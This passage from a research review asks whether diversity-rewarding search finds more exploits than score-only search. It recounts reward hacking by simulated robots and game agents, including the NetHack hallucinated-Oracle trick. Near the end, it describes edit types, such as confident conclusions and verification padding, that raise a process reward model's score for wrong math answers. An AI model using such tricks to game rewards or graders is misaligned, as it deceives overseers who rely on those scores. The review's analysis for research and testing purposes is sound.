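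That gap overstates the difference in what the searches found. The evolution strategy found a solution in 60% of the mazes but didn't always keep it. When Feiden and Garcke rewarded it only for novelty, it found one in 64%, so rewarding difference hardly helped. Most of MAP-Elites' advantage must have come from something else, such as storing elites, breeding from them, or making candidates by random mutation instead of the evolution strategy's directed steps.

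*Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) notes that few studies compare quality-diversity search with methods that pursue several objectives at once. When quality-diversity search beats a search that optimizes a single score, the advantage may come from the extra information in its descriptors rather than from preserving diversity.

### Proofs about running time

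*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) uses mathematical proofs to compare how many tests MAP-Elites and a plain evolutionary algorithm need. Both algorithms could store the same number of solutions and used the same mutations. They differed only in which solution a new one had to beat. In MAP-Elites it was the one already in the new solution's cell, and in the plain algorithm it was the worst one in the population.

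One of their problems can be described as placing cameras to watch roads. Suppose there are 11 towns in the east and 19 in the west, with a road from every eastern town to every western town, for a total of 209 roads. A planner can put cameras in at most 11 towns. Each camera watches every road into its town, and the score is the number of roads watched. Cameras in all 11 eastern towns watch all 209 roads, while cameras in 11 western towns watch only 121.

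An optimizer that reaches the western arrangement is likely to get stuck there. Removing a camera lowers the score, and adding a twelfth exceeds the limit. Moving one camera to the east lowers the score to 119 roads, because it watches some roads that the western cameras already covered. Moving two also gives 119, and moving three gives 121 again. The score only improves if a single mutation moves at least four cameras, which is very unlikely. In larger versions of the problem, the number of cameras that must move together grows with the number of towns.

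MAP-Elites avoids the trap if its descriptor is the number of cameras. The best place for one camera is an eastern town, which has 19 roads. Adding a second eastern camera gives 38, the best score for two. Each elite is one step from the best solution for the next cell, so the search can move from cell to cell until it reaches 209, an example of goal switching that mathematicians can analyze.

Qian and colleagues proved that MAP-Elites reaches at least 63% of the best possible score on a broad class of problems with diminishing returns, including the road problem. They showed that the expected number of tests it needs to do so grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They also proved that on large versions of the road problem, the plain algorithm needs an exponentially growing number of tests, on average, to score much above half of the best possible. They found a similar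 gap in a second problem, which asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that covers everything.

In the proof, the exponential average comes from starts where one initial solution happens to be the trap and all the others break the size limit. Copies of the trap then fill the population. Such starts are exponentially rare, but escaping from them takes so long that the average is still exponential. The proof doesn't show that a typical run of the plain algorithm gets stuck.

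The proofs also depend on a descriptor that marks a route to good solutions. Bossek and Sudholt's *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) analyzes the problem of connecting all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. MAP-Elites solves it efficiently if the descriptor counts the separate pieces of the network, so that each successive cell is one step closer to a connected network. A designer who sorts robots by height and weight has no guarantee that neighboring cells form a route to a simulator error.

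None of these proofs is about exploits, but they hold regardless of what the designer intended the score to reward. So it is reasonable to infer that if the highest-scoring solution is an exploit, and the descriptor happens to mark out a route to it, MAP-Elites can reach it in cases where a plain search gets stuck. This only applies to problems with the right structure, and nobody has shown that problems with simulator errors or flawed judges have that structure.

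Even then, a guarantee of 63% may not be enough to produce the exploit. If the exploit scores 100 and the best honest solution scores 70, the honest solution meets the guarantee. If the exploit scores 1,000, a solution must score at least 630 to meet the guarantee, and no honest solution scores that high.

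## Reports from simulated creatures, robots and game agents

Many accounts of exploits are anecdotes from researchers who came across them while running a search for some other purpose. Lehman and colleagues collected such anecdotes from evolutionary computation, and Dharna and colleagues later collected more from other parts of machine learning. Sorting them by whether the algorithm rewarded or preserved diverse behavior gives a rough first check on whether diversity pressure leads to more exploits.

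### Searches that rewarded different behavior

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the MAP-Elites search that produced the six-legged elbow-walker. Each gait was a list of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joints' swings. The score was the distance the simulated robot moved forward in five seconds. The grid had five levels of ground contact for each foot, from 0 to 1, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

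After 20 million tests, MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells, or 83% of the grid. When Cully and colleagues instead generated 20 million gaits at random, they filled about 8,600, or 55%. The elites from MAP-Elites were also faster, averaging 0.22 meters per second compared with 0.06. MAP-Elites reached kinds of behavior that random testing missed, as the argument for diversity pressure requires. But the comparison did not include a search for speed alone, and it showed how many cells each method filled, not which ones.

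The elbow-walker filled the cell for no foot contact, and the same trick may have filled others. If it also worked for robots whose feet each touched the ground either never or a quarter of the time, it could have filled up to 2⁶ = 64 cells, or 0.4% of the grid. Neither Cully and colleagues nor Lehman and colleagues report how many cells it filled.

Cully and colleagues also guarded against a measurement error that could have rewarded a robot for flipping over. The real robot estimated its distance with a camera, and if it flipped over, the estimate could be wrong by several meters. Its best gaits covered about 1.6 meters in a five-second test, so a false reading of 3 meters would have beaten all of them. The researchers set any reading below zero or above 2 meters to zero.

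The second robot, a simulated humanoid trained with an algorithm called PPGA, slid along on its hips. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) tested PPGA on several walking tasks. For the humanoid, the score was forward speed, and the descriptor was the fraction of time each foot touched the ground.

Simulations like this one usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, because a robot that has fallen rarely learns anything useful. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra's team removed that rule, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Each foot almost never touched the ground, which the team had thought impossible.

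Dharna and colleagues describe PPGA as based on novelty search and say that it did not reward the robot for solving the task. The original paper shows otherwise. Batra and colleagues built PPGA on an earlier quality-diversity algorithm, and it rewards speed as well as difference. It works roughly as follows:

1. PPGA keeps one current controller, the neural network that moves the robot. It estimates which changes to the controller would increase speed and which would increase each foot's contact with the ground.
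2. It mixes these changes in random proportions to make a batch of new controllers.
3. It tests the new controllers and ranks them by how far each one beats the score required in its cell. Empty cells require very little, so a controller that reaches one tends to rank high.
4. It moves the current controller in the direction that improved the archive most, and repeats.

A slow hip-slide can therefore earn credit for reaching an empty cell, and a faster one can earn more credit for improving on it. Near-copies can earn credit too, because the algorithm that PPGA builds on raises a cell's required score only part of the way toward the new score after each success. Suppose a cell requires a score of 0, the rate of increase is 0.1, and a controller scores 100. The requirement rises to 10, so a later controller that scores 60 still counts as an improvement.

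PPGA also weakens one reason to think that rewarding diversity might produce fewer exploits, namely that it might leave a search too weak to perfect a difficult one. MAP-Elites had trouble improving large neural networks in experiments by Templier and colleagues, but PPGA makes its improvements with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Batra and colleagues report that on the humanoid task PPGA performed as well as PPO alone while also producing a varied archive.

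It is unclear whether the humanoid needed diversity pressure to start sliding. The usual rule ends a trial as soon as the robot falls, so no algorithm could have found the trick under that rule. Dharna and colleagues do not describe a run of PPO alone with the rule removed. In such a run, the robot might have learned the same slide if sliding was easier to learn than walking, or it might have learned to run.

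The humanoid and the elbow-walker both came from quality-diversity searches that sorted gaits by foot contact. Each grid therefore had a cell that no ordinary walker could fill, and each search gave credit for filling it. Dharna and colleagues take the close resemblance between the two robots as a sign that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely find similar exploits, but it may be due more to the choice of descriptor.

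Whether the humanoid was cheating is debatable, as it was with the elbow-walker. Sliding is an exploit if the designer wanted a humanoid that walks, but Batra's team removed the rule to see what else the humanoid could do.

The third case is the robot arm that forced open its disabled gripper. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters were using MAP-Elites to collect ways of moving a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Once it had forced the gripper open, the arm could carry the box to a broad range of positions instead of pushing it around. This case comes closest of all these to showing a single exploit that fills many cells, because the experimenters wanted the collection to cover those positions. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many positions depended on the trick.

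### Searches that rewarded only the score

The clearest case without diversity pressure involves *Q\*bert*, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. A team at the University of Freiburg trained an agent with a simple version of evolution strategies. The agent found two bugs, one of which involved luring an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awarded points for killing the enemy but did not take away a life, so the agent could keep doing this.

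The other, more valuable bug raised the best score that any algorithm had achieved from about 24,000 to nearly a million. If the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent collected points as it hopped around. Lehman and colleagues report that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about this bug after decades of play. So a search for score alone found two exploits, one of them severe and previously unknown.

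Reinforcement learning agents that maximize a score have found exploits too. Dharna and colleagues retell an example from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

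Karl Sims's virtual creatures also exploited errors in his simulator. It originally calculated movement with the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats the rate of change as constant during each step. The errors are small for slow movements but build up for fast ones. Creatures that were supposed to swim twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly and gained energy from these errors. Creatures that were supposed to jump knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

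The soft robots of Nick Cheney and colleagues exploited a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator used small time steps for robots made of many blocks and larger steps for robots made of few. A block falls farther in a larger step before the simulator checks for a collision. For example, at 1 meter per second it falls 1 millimeter in 0.001 seconds, but 1 centimeter in 0.01 seconds. Evolution produced robots with only a few blocks, whose bottoms could sink into the ground during a large step. The simulator then pushed the robot back up, and by repeating this the robot vibrated across the ground. Cheney's team fixed the problem by damping contact with the ground, setting a minimum size, and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

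Peter Krcah's pole-vaulters instead exploited a flaw in the score by toppling over, which swung their feet into the air. The creatures in his first experiments stood about 15 centimeters tall and jumped about 7 centimeters. Under the revised score, some of the creatures that toppled over appeared to jump nearly ten times as high.

In their short accounts of the work of Sims, Krcah and Cheney, Lehman and colleagues mention no reward for new behavior. They also don't say whether any of the three preserved variety among genomes, the encoded designs that an evolutionary program copies and mutates. One way to do this is to make candidates with similar genomes share credit. Such a rule is not diversity pressure in the sense used here, because it would protect two creatures with very different genomes even if both fall forward. If a small mutation made a falling creature twitch instead, novelty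 search would reward the change, but a rule based only on genomes would barely reward it. Preserving varied genomes could still help a weak exploit survive, which would complicate a comparison with searches that have no such rule.

Some exploits from the diversity-rewarding searches resemble ones reported here. When a change to a simulator accidentally disabled the main motor of a robot arm called OSCAR-6, evolution found another way to turn the arm. The arm moved its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that its inertia turned the whole robot. Evolution took five times as long as it had with a working motor. This exploit resembles forcing open a disabled gripper, but as far as Lehman and colleagues report, the experimenters rewarded the arm only for reaching a target. In the video game *NERO*, evolved characters learned to wiggle up vertical walls. Similarly, the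 four-legged robot that Templier and colleagues trained with evolution strategies jumped over the wall of its maze.

These cases show that exploits can arise without diversity pressure. Fixing each flaw and running the search again is another way to find several exploit mechanisms. In the hide-and-seek game that Dharna and colleagues describe, the first playing area had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the designers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to surf on boxes, and the hiders learned to remove ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at the right angle.

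Fixing a flaw has some of the same effect as rewarding novelty, because the old exploit no longer scores well and the search has to find something else. But it reveals flaws one at a time, and someone has to notice and repair each one before the search can move on. Competition also pushed the hide-and-seek agents to change, because each team's improvements made the other team's old strategies less effective.

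### The NetHack agent

One exploit is hard to put in either group. *NetHack* is a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters. One standard task rewards an agent for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. The software counts the task as complete when a character next to the agent looks like the Oracle.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on this task with help from a language model. They showed the model pairs of messages from the game, such as a message that a door has opened, and asked which it preferred. They used its answers to train a second reward, which the agent received in addition to the reward for finding the Oracle.

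The agent completed the task in about 30% of attempts, though Dharna and colleagues report 40%. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then killed the mold and ate its corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it, and if the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle.

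Dharna and colleagues report that the Motif team suspected their reward had strengthened the search, so that it explored deeply enough to reach rare parts of the game. The comparisons in the original paper give less support to the idea that diversity pressure finds more exploits, because rewarding novelty was not enough to produce this one. An agent trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle did not discover the exploit. Another agent that also received a bonus for unfamiliar observations learned nothing useful on this task. Klissarov and colleagues tried two other exploration bonuses and found no benefit over the first.

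The language model's preferences seem to have mattered more. Agents trained only on the new reward killed more monsters and lived longer than agents trained on the game's own score, and the hallucination trick depends on both fighting and survival. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the new reward gave the agent abilities it could use to exploit the original one. They call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behavior alone can produce an exploit when an agent maximizes both.

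Motif does include some encouragement of variety. It divides the reward for a message by a power of the number of times that message has appeared in the current attempt:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \geq \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *r*<sub>ϕ</sub>(*m*) is the value that the trained reward model assigns to message *m*, *N*(*m*) is the count, and the designers choose β and the minimum value ϵ. If β were 1, a message worth 0.9 would earn 0.9 the first time, 0.45 the second and 0.3 the third. The shrinking reward encourages the agent to make different things happen during one attempt, but the agent gets nothing extra for behaving differently from other agents or from its own past attempts. This pressure is weaker than the pressure in novelty search or MAP-Elites, and different in kind.

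This rule also cannot explain the exploit by itself. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model but kept almost the same meaning, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The agent also did fairly well in a version of the task that did not count hallucinated Oracles, though it succeeded less often. So the same method could produce either the exploit or the intended behavior, depending on the prompt's wording.

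The NetHack case supports the broader claim that a search able to get further in a task can find flaws that weaker searches never reach. Rewarding diversity could get a search further by helping it past a dead end. Better skills, more computing power or a well-chosen starting point could also get it further.

### What the stories can and cannot establish

The table sorts the main cases by method and shows how far each exploit is known to have spread through an archive.

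| Case | Search method | Reward for different behavior | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged robot walks on its elbows | MAP-Elites | Yes | One cell |
| Humanoid slides on its hips | PPGA | Yes | Gaits with almost no foot contact |
| Arm forces its gripper open | MAP-Elites | Yes | Many box positions, no count |
| *Q\*bert* bugs | Evolution strategies | No | No archive |
| Creatures of Sims, Krcah and Cheney | Evolution toward a score | None mentioned | No archive |
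| Hallucinated Oracle in *NetHack* | Reinforcement learning | Only within an attempt | No archive |

Comparing the number of cases in each group would be misleading because of how the stories were collected. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 stories, of which 16 are new firsthand accounts and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public sources. Both teams were looking for surprises, so they were unlikely to include searches that found no exploit or repeats of familiar exploits.

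The totals also depend on how many people use each method. Suppose 900 projects search for score alone and 100 reward diversity, and exploits turn up in 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. The first group would produce 90 stories and the second 20, even though rewarding diversity had doubled the chance of an exploit. If researchers then sent in a tenth of the first group's stories and half of the second's, a collection would contain nine from the first group and ten from the second. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, so we can't tell from the collections which kind of search finds exploits more often.

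Exploits are also easier to notice in some places than in others. A search for score alone usually returns one solution, so an exploit such as falling over is obvious to anyone who watches it. Cully and colleagues made eight archives of about 13,000 gaits each, and watching every gait in one archive for five seconds would take 18 hours. People are more likely to look at a cell that should be empty, which is where the elbow-walker turned up. An exploit in a cell that also has legitimate solutions could easily go unnoticed. The reports may therefore understate how many exploits archives contain and overstate the importance of supposedly impossible cells.

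These reports contain little evidence that exploits fill many niches. None gives the number of cells that an exploit filled. Two describe an exploit in a single extreme part of a grid, and the gripper story suggests that one trick worked across many positions. The reports make the claim plausible for some tasks, but they do not show what share of an archive exploits usually fill.

Counting them would not always be difficult. Cully and colleagues measured the angle of the robot's body because they tested it as an alternative descriptor. A short program could have used those angles to flag every elite that spent most of its run upside down, and someone could then have watched a sample to check whether they were walking on their elbows.

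## Comparisons in a hockey game and in tests of trained policies

The controlled comparison closest to the question of exploits comes from the game company Electronic Arts. Fuchs and colleagues trained agents with and without a reward for diversity on a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Most other comparisons look for situations in which a trained agent fails, which is a related but different problem.

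### The hockey experiment

Playtesters at Electronic Arts look for tactics that beat the computer-controlled goalie too easily, and they repeat the search whenever developers change the game. Fuchs and colleagues trained agents to do some of this work. Each agent controls one forward, who starts near the center line and faces only the goalie. The agent earns a reward for every goal, for moving the puck closer to the net, and for taking shots that the game rates as likely to go in.

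Their method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains such agents one after another:

1. Train an agent until it scores in 90% of attempts or stops improving for 50,000 training steps.
2. Let the best version of the agent play until it has scored 100 goals. Note the average position of its shots and its most common type of shot.
3. Add that position and type to a list of known strategies, unless the agent scores in fewer than 10% of attempts.
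4. Train a new agent from scratch with the same reward, but pay nothing for a shot of a listed type from within 2 meters of the listed position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Suppose the list contains a backhand from a certain spot. A backhand taken 1 meter from that spot earns nothing, but one taken 3 meters from it earns the full reward, as does a wrist shot from the spot itself. The game's developers set the 2-meter limit, and a playtester who wants more variety can raise it.

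For comparison, the researchers trained 20 agents separately with the full reward, changing only the random starting point. Nine learned to take a snapshot, a quick shot with little backswing, from the left side of the goal, and the other 11 learned to take a backhand from the right. RAID found both strategies and eight more within ten rounds. The researchers showed the results of their first RAID run to the development team, and six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found by hand. These exploits still worked because the experiment used an outdated version of the game.

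Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID once for ten rounds and once for 30. In the longer run, 11 rounds ended below the 10% threshold, most of them late:

| Rounds | Strategies that passed the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 6 |
| 21–30 | 3 |

The ordinary runs took between 16 and 152 minutes each, so all 20 together took between 8 and 48 hours. RAID took 14 hours for ten rounds and 48 hours for 30, or about 84 and 96 minutes per round. A round of RAID therefore takes about as long as an ordinary run, but is much more likely to produce something new. When two strategies turn up about equally often, it takes three ordinary runs on average to see both, and the other 17 mostly repeat them.

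### Variety, speed and candidate exploits

RAID's list is empty in the first round, so that round is an ordinary search. If it finds an exploit, withholding reward did not help find it sooner. RAID could reach its first exploit faster than ordinary search only if the first strategy is legitimate. RAID would then search for a different strategy, while another ordinary run would probably return to one of the same two shots. The experiment measured a gain in variety but did not measure time to the first exploit.

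The added variety probably includes exploits. The ordinary runs found only two strategies, so at least four of the six known exploits appeared only when RAID withheld reward for earlier strategies.

More ordinary runs might have found some of them. If a third strategy had a 14% chance of appearing in each run, 20 runs would still miss it about 5% of the time, and they would often miss a rarer one. The comparison also records only the final strategy from each ordinary run. An agent may have scored in several other ways during training before it settled on one, so logging every goal would have been a fairer way to test what ordinary search can find.

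A strategy that scores often is only a candidate exploit until playtesters have judged it. The published study doesn't say which strategies the playtesters considered exploits, so nobody else can check whether the two ordinary strategies were among them.

Several strategies could also exploit the same flaw. A goalie who moves across the net too slowly, for example, might concede from several places more than 2 meters apart. The match with the playtesters' findings is some evidence that the six strategies differed in a way that mattered to people, but Fuchs and colleagues don't report whether each had a separate cause in the goalie's program. A rule based only on position could also treat different strategies as the same. In rounds 12 and 13 of the longer run, the agents shot from almost the same place but skated in from opposite sides, one to take a backhand and the other a snapshot.

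Averaging the shot positions can miss repeats. One agent shot from either of two places, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the 2-meter circle around the average. Later agents could repeat those shots and still earn the full reward. The two RAID runs also found somewhat different strategies. The strategy from round 8 of each run never appeared in the other run, so a strategy's absence from a later run doesn't prove that developers have fixed it.

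### Other tests of games

Game testers rewarded exploration before RAID. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a 2019 system that balanced making progress in a game against exploring it. Its evaluation, which included two commercial combat games, found three new bugs that the developers confirmed. The survey also covers a 2021 experiment in which agents rewarded for novelty reached more of a complex 3D level than earlier exploration techniques did. Reaching more of a level gives a tester more chances to find a flaw, but it doesn't measure how many exploits the agents found. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) adds novelty search to a program that generates tests for games, and found no earlier use of novelty search for game testing.

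*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used a version of MAP-Elites to test TiZero, a team of agents that had trained for 45 days to play simulated soccer. The search varied the starting positions of the players and the ball, looking for positions from which a reference team, usually a weaker one, did better against TiZero than TiZero did against a copy of itself. It used a separate grid for each of 51 reference teams, and each grid divided the field into 160 areas by the position of the ball.

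The search found positions all over the field where TiZero played badly. In about 90% of the stored positions, a nominally weaker team outperformed TiZero. In the worst cases, TiZero's players shot into their own goal, passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and failed to stop opponents who ran slowly with the ball. A single weakness, such as poor handling of the offside rule, could explain many of the stored positions.

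Samvelyan and colleagues compared their method, which mutates positions stored in an archive, with random positions and with a search that filled the same archive only with random positions. Their method performed best. It did about as well as the random archive early on and better later, which supports the idea that mutating stored elites helps find worse failures. However, neither alternative tried to find the single worst position, so the experiment can't show how a search for score alone would have done.

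*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two ways of choosing tests for agents that play video games. One keeps the hardest 2,500 tests, and the other keeps hard tests from different niches. In the game *Asterix*, agents failed 95% of the hardest tests, and one agent accounted for 91% of the passes. When the tests came from different niches, passes were spread almost evenly among the agents, which suggests that the tests differed more in what they required of agents. In *Breakout*, both methods spread the passes evenly, so choosing for difficulty alone produced a varied set.

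### Finding failures of trained policies

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Besides the policy that lands a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), Mazouni and colleagues tested one that walks a two-legged robot over obstacles (Bipedal Walker) and one that picks up and drops off a passenger on a grid (Taxi).

The researchers compared MAP-Elites, novelty search, random testing and a fuzzer called MDPFuzz. MAP-Elites searched for situations that lowered the policy's reward, on the assumption that a policy with a low reward is failing or close to it. Novelty search ignored the reward. MDPFuzz mutates starting situations and selects more often those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of events, so it also has some diversity pressure. The researchers ran each method for 5,000 tests with each of ten random seeds. The table shows how many different failing situations each method found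 compared with random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | Up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty search did better than MAP-Elites on one task and worse than random testing on another, and its results varied more from seed to seed. The success of novelty search also depended heavily on the behavior descriptor. When Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of descriptors for the walker, novelty search found from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more, while MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more.

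Methods that found more failures did not always find more kinds of failure. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, and novelty search in 138% more, but their crashes ended in states up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. On the other two tasks, neither method found failures in significantly more cells. The extra failures they found on the walker task must therefore have fallen mostly into cells where random testing also found failures. In Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but they ended in states up to 50% farther apart than those from random testing.

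These results provide little direct evidence about exploits, because the tester was looking for real crashes. An exploit here would be a safe landing that the software recorded as a crash. Random testing is also a weak baseline for this purpose, because it neither tries to lower the policy's reward nor favors diversity. MAP-Elites does both, so either feature could explain why it does better.

### How soon the first failure appears

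Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the same MAP-Elites method on policies that rarely failed. In each task, fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests had produced a failure. They counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 runs. They also tested their own method, which spreads tests evenly over the possible starting situations but begins with those a person would expect to be hard.

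| Task | MAP-Elites | Random testing | Even spread, hard cases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 1,617 | 492 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 567 | 533 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 656 | 2,177 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,789 | 1,261 | 525 |

On average, MAP-Elites was slower than random testing on three of the four tasks, partly because it begins with random tests. Mazouni and colleagues used 1,000, and Lin and colleagues adopted those settings for Lunar Lander. A first failure after about 550 tests would usually come before the algorithm began generating tests from its archive, so the near tie on that task is unsurprising. A few unlucky runs also raised the averages. On the humanoid task, the slowest MAP-Elites run needed 7,992 tests, compared with 3,069 for the slowest random testing run.

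The score also matters. In Cart Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and every success earns exactly 500 points. A start that almost made the agent drop the pole scores the same as an easy one, so MAP-Elites can't use the score to search toward failures. In Mountain Car, an agent loses a point for every step it takes to climb a hill, so starts close to a failure have lower rewards. There, MAP-Elites found its first failure in less than a third of the tests that random testing needed.

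Once MAP-Elites had found a failure, it concentrated on mutating that failure. It found many failures, but its starting situations were less varied than random ones, and on Cart Pole it missed a group of failures that started with the cart near the left edge. MAP-Elites spreads solutions over the behaviors in its grid, and many of those behaviors can come from similar starting situations.

A flat score can also hinder a search after the first failure. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes tests of robots that work with people, in which every failure to finish on time earns the same score. Once an algorithm that rewards only improvements has filled the cells for these failures, it has no basis for favoring one over another. Nikolaidis's remedy is to raise a cell's required score gradually, as PPGA did for the humanoid that slid on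 its hips. Suppose every failure scores 100, and each cell's required score starts at 0 and moves halfway to 100 with each failure found there. A cell with one failure then requires 50, and a cell with three requires 87.5. Another failure counts as an improvement of 50 in the first cell but only 12.5 in the second, so the search moves toward the cell it has visited less.

Nikolaidis and collaborators used this rule with a model that predicted test outcomes, and found failures with visibly different causes. In one, a person moved too fast for the robot to work out which package they wanted, and both reached for the same one. In another, the robot guessed correctly, but the layout pushed its arm to its joint limits. In a related task, uniform random sampling covered much less of the archive, but that comparison again did not include a search for score alone.

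### Comparisons with a search for failures alone

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) provide the missing baseline, a search that doesn't reward diversity. The baseline is INDAGO, a tool that uses an agent's training history to predict which starting situations will make it fail. Its genetic algorithm is designed only to raise the predicted chance of failure. They extended it into INDAGO-Nexus, which also rewards each test for differing from those already selected. They ran each version 50 times on a parking agent, a self-driving car and a humanoid, and grouped failures by how the agent moved.

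In the median parking run, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (10 compared with 14.5) but more kinds of failure (seven compared with five). On the driving task, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 kinds and INDAGO found three. On the humanoid, each found one kind. Fewer repeats and more variety is the trade-off we would expect if the argument for diversity pressure is right.

The gain in parking depended on how INDAGO-Nexus picked its final tests. Each search produced a set of candidates with different balances between likelihood of failure and diversity. When Bartlett and colleagues picked the best compromise, they found seven kinds of failure. When they kept the same diversity measure in the search but picked the candidate most likely to fail, they found four, one fewer than INDAGO. On the driving task, picking the candidate most likely to fail gave six kinds, slightly more than picking the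 best compromise.

INDAGO-Nexus also found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner, depending on the task, but diversity pressure may not be the reason. INDAGO's times barely varied between runs, as if each search ran for a fixed period, while INDAGO-Nexus stopped a search early when it was no longer making progress. Bartlett and colleagues also ran a few of the driving configurations on a considerably faster computer.

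*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found a smaller advantage. Both tools start from failures recorded during training and may find them again, so it counted only failures that were missing from the training log. Out of 50 parking tests, INDAGO-Nexus produced an average of 5.7 new failures, and a genetic algorithm that used the same kind of predictor without a reward for difference produced 5.4. Improving the genetic algorithm's predictions by averaging ten such models raised its count to 11.2, a much larger gain than rewarding difference gave. The test counted new failures rather than kinds of failure, so it doesn't contradict the gain in variety that Bartlett and colleagues measured.

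Results from Xu and colleagues' own predictor also cast doubt on whether variety requires diversity pressure. The predictor learns how the agent and its surroundings behave, predicts how a test would unfold, and estimates the chance of failure. The searches that used it had no reward for difference, yet when the researchers sorted failures into two to 40 groups, these searches covered the most groups at almost every setting. On the humanoid and driving tasks, the search that found the most new failures sampled 3,000 candidates and tested those the predictor rated most likely to fail. Such a sample is already varied, so a predictor that recognizes many kinds of failure can pick out a varied set from it. INDAGO's genetic algorithm breeds from the failures it already has, which may be why adding a reward for difference helped it.

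## Comparisons on learned scoring models

Most of the tests in the previous section counted genuine failures, such as crashes. Learned scoring models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can search for answers that score well even though a program shows they are wrong.

A process reward model is a language model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually to a math problem. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, to guide the search for a solution, or to reward another language model during training. If a wrong solution scores higher than a right one, any optimizer that relies on the scores will favor the wrong one.

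These uses often need one score for the whole solution, so the developer also has to choose how to combine the step scores. Taking the mean gives every step equal weight, while taking the minimum uses only the score of the lowest-scoring step.

### A search for wrong solutions that score higher

Shihab and Afrin ran their main test on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They took 120 worked solutions to grade-school math problems and attacked the 107 whose final answers a program confirmed as correct. Every attack was an edit of one of five types:

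| Edit type | What it does | What its size measures |
|---|---|---|
| Confident conclusion | Gives a wrong answer and adds a confident ending with no justification | Length of the ending |
| Verification padding | Surrounds a wrong answer with fluent checks that add no evidence | Number of checks |
| Authoritative wrapper | Puts a wrong answer in formal mathematical language | Amount of formal language |
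| Nearby overwrite | Changes the final number to a nearby wrong one | Distance from the right number |
| Repeated assertion | States the wrong answer several times | Number of repeats |

The grid has 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five sizes. The search for each problem begins with one edit of each type. MAP-Elites then makes 40 more by changing the type of a stored edit or moving its size up or down one level. A program checks that each edited answer is wrong, and each cell keeps the edit with the largest exploit gain. The search runs 45 tests per problem and 4,815 in all.

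Shihab and Afrin then merged the results into one grid and kept the largest gain in each cell. A cell therefore counts as exploited if an edit of that type and size worked on at least one of the 107 problems.

When Shihab and Afrin averaged the step scores, the search found 44 exploits, about 1% of the edits it tested. The exploits affected 18 problems and filled 10 of the 25 cells. The largest raised the score by 0.294, but most were much weaker. Only four problems had an exploit that gained more than 0.1, and only three had one that gained more than 0.2. When they used the minimum step score instead, the search found one exploit.

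The minimum gave less protection elsewhere. On a set of harder problems, the search found 41 exploits with the mean and 19 with the minimum, although the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020. On a second process reward model, built on Llama 3.1, it found 645 exploits with the mean and 675 with the minimum. This model had exploits in every cell, but its largest gain was only 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would have excluded all 645 exploits found with the mean.

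### Why padding raises the score

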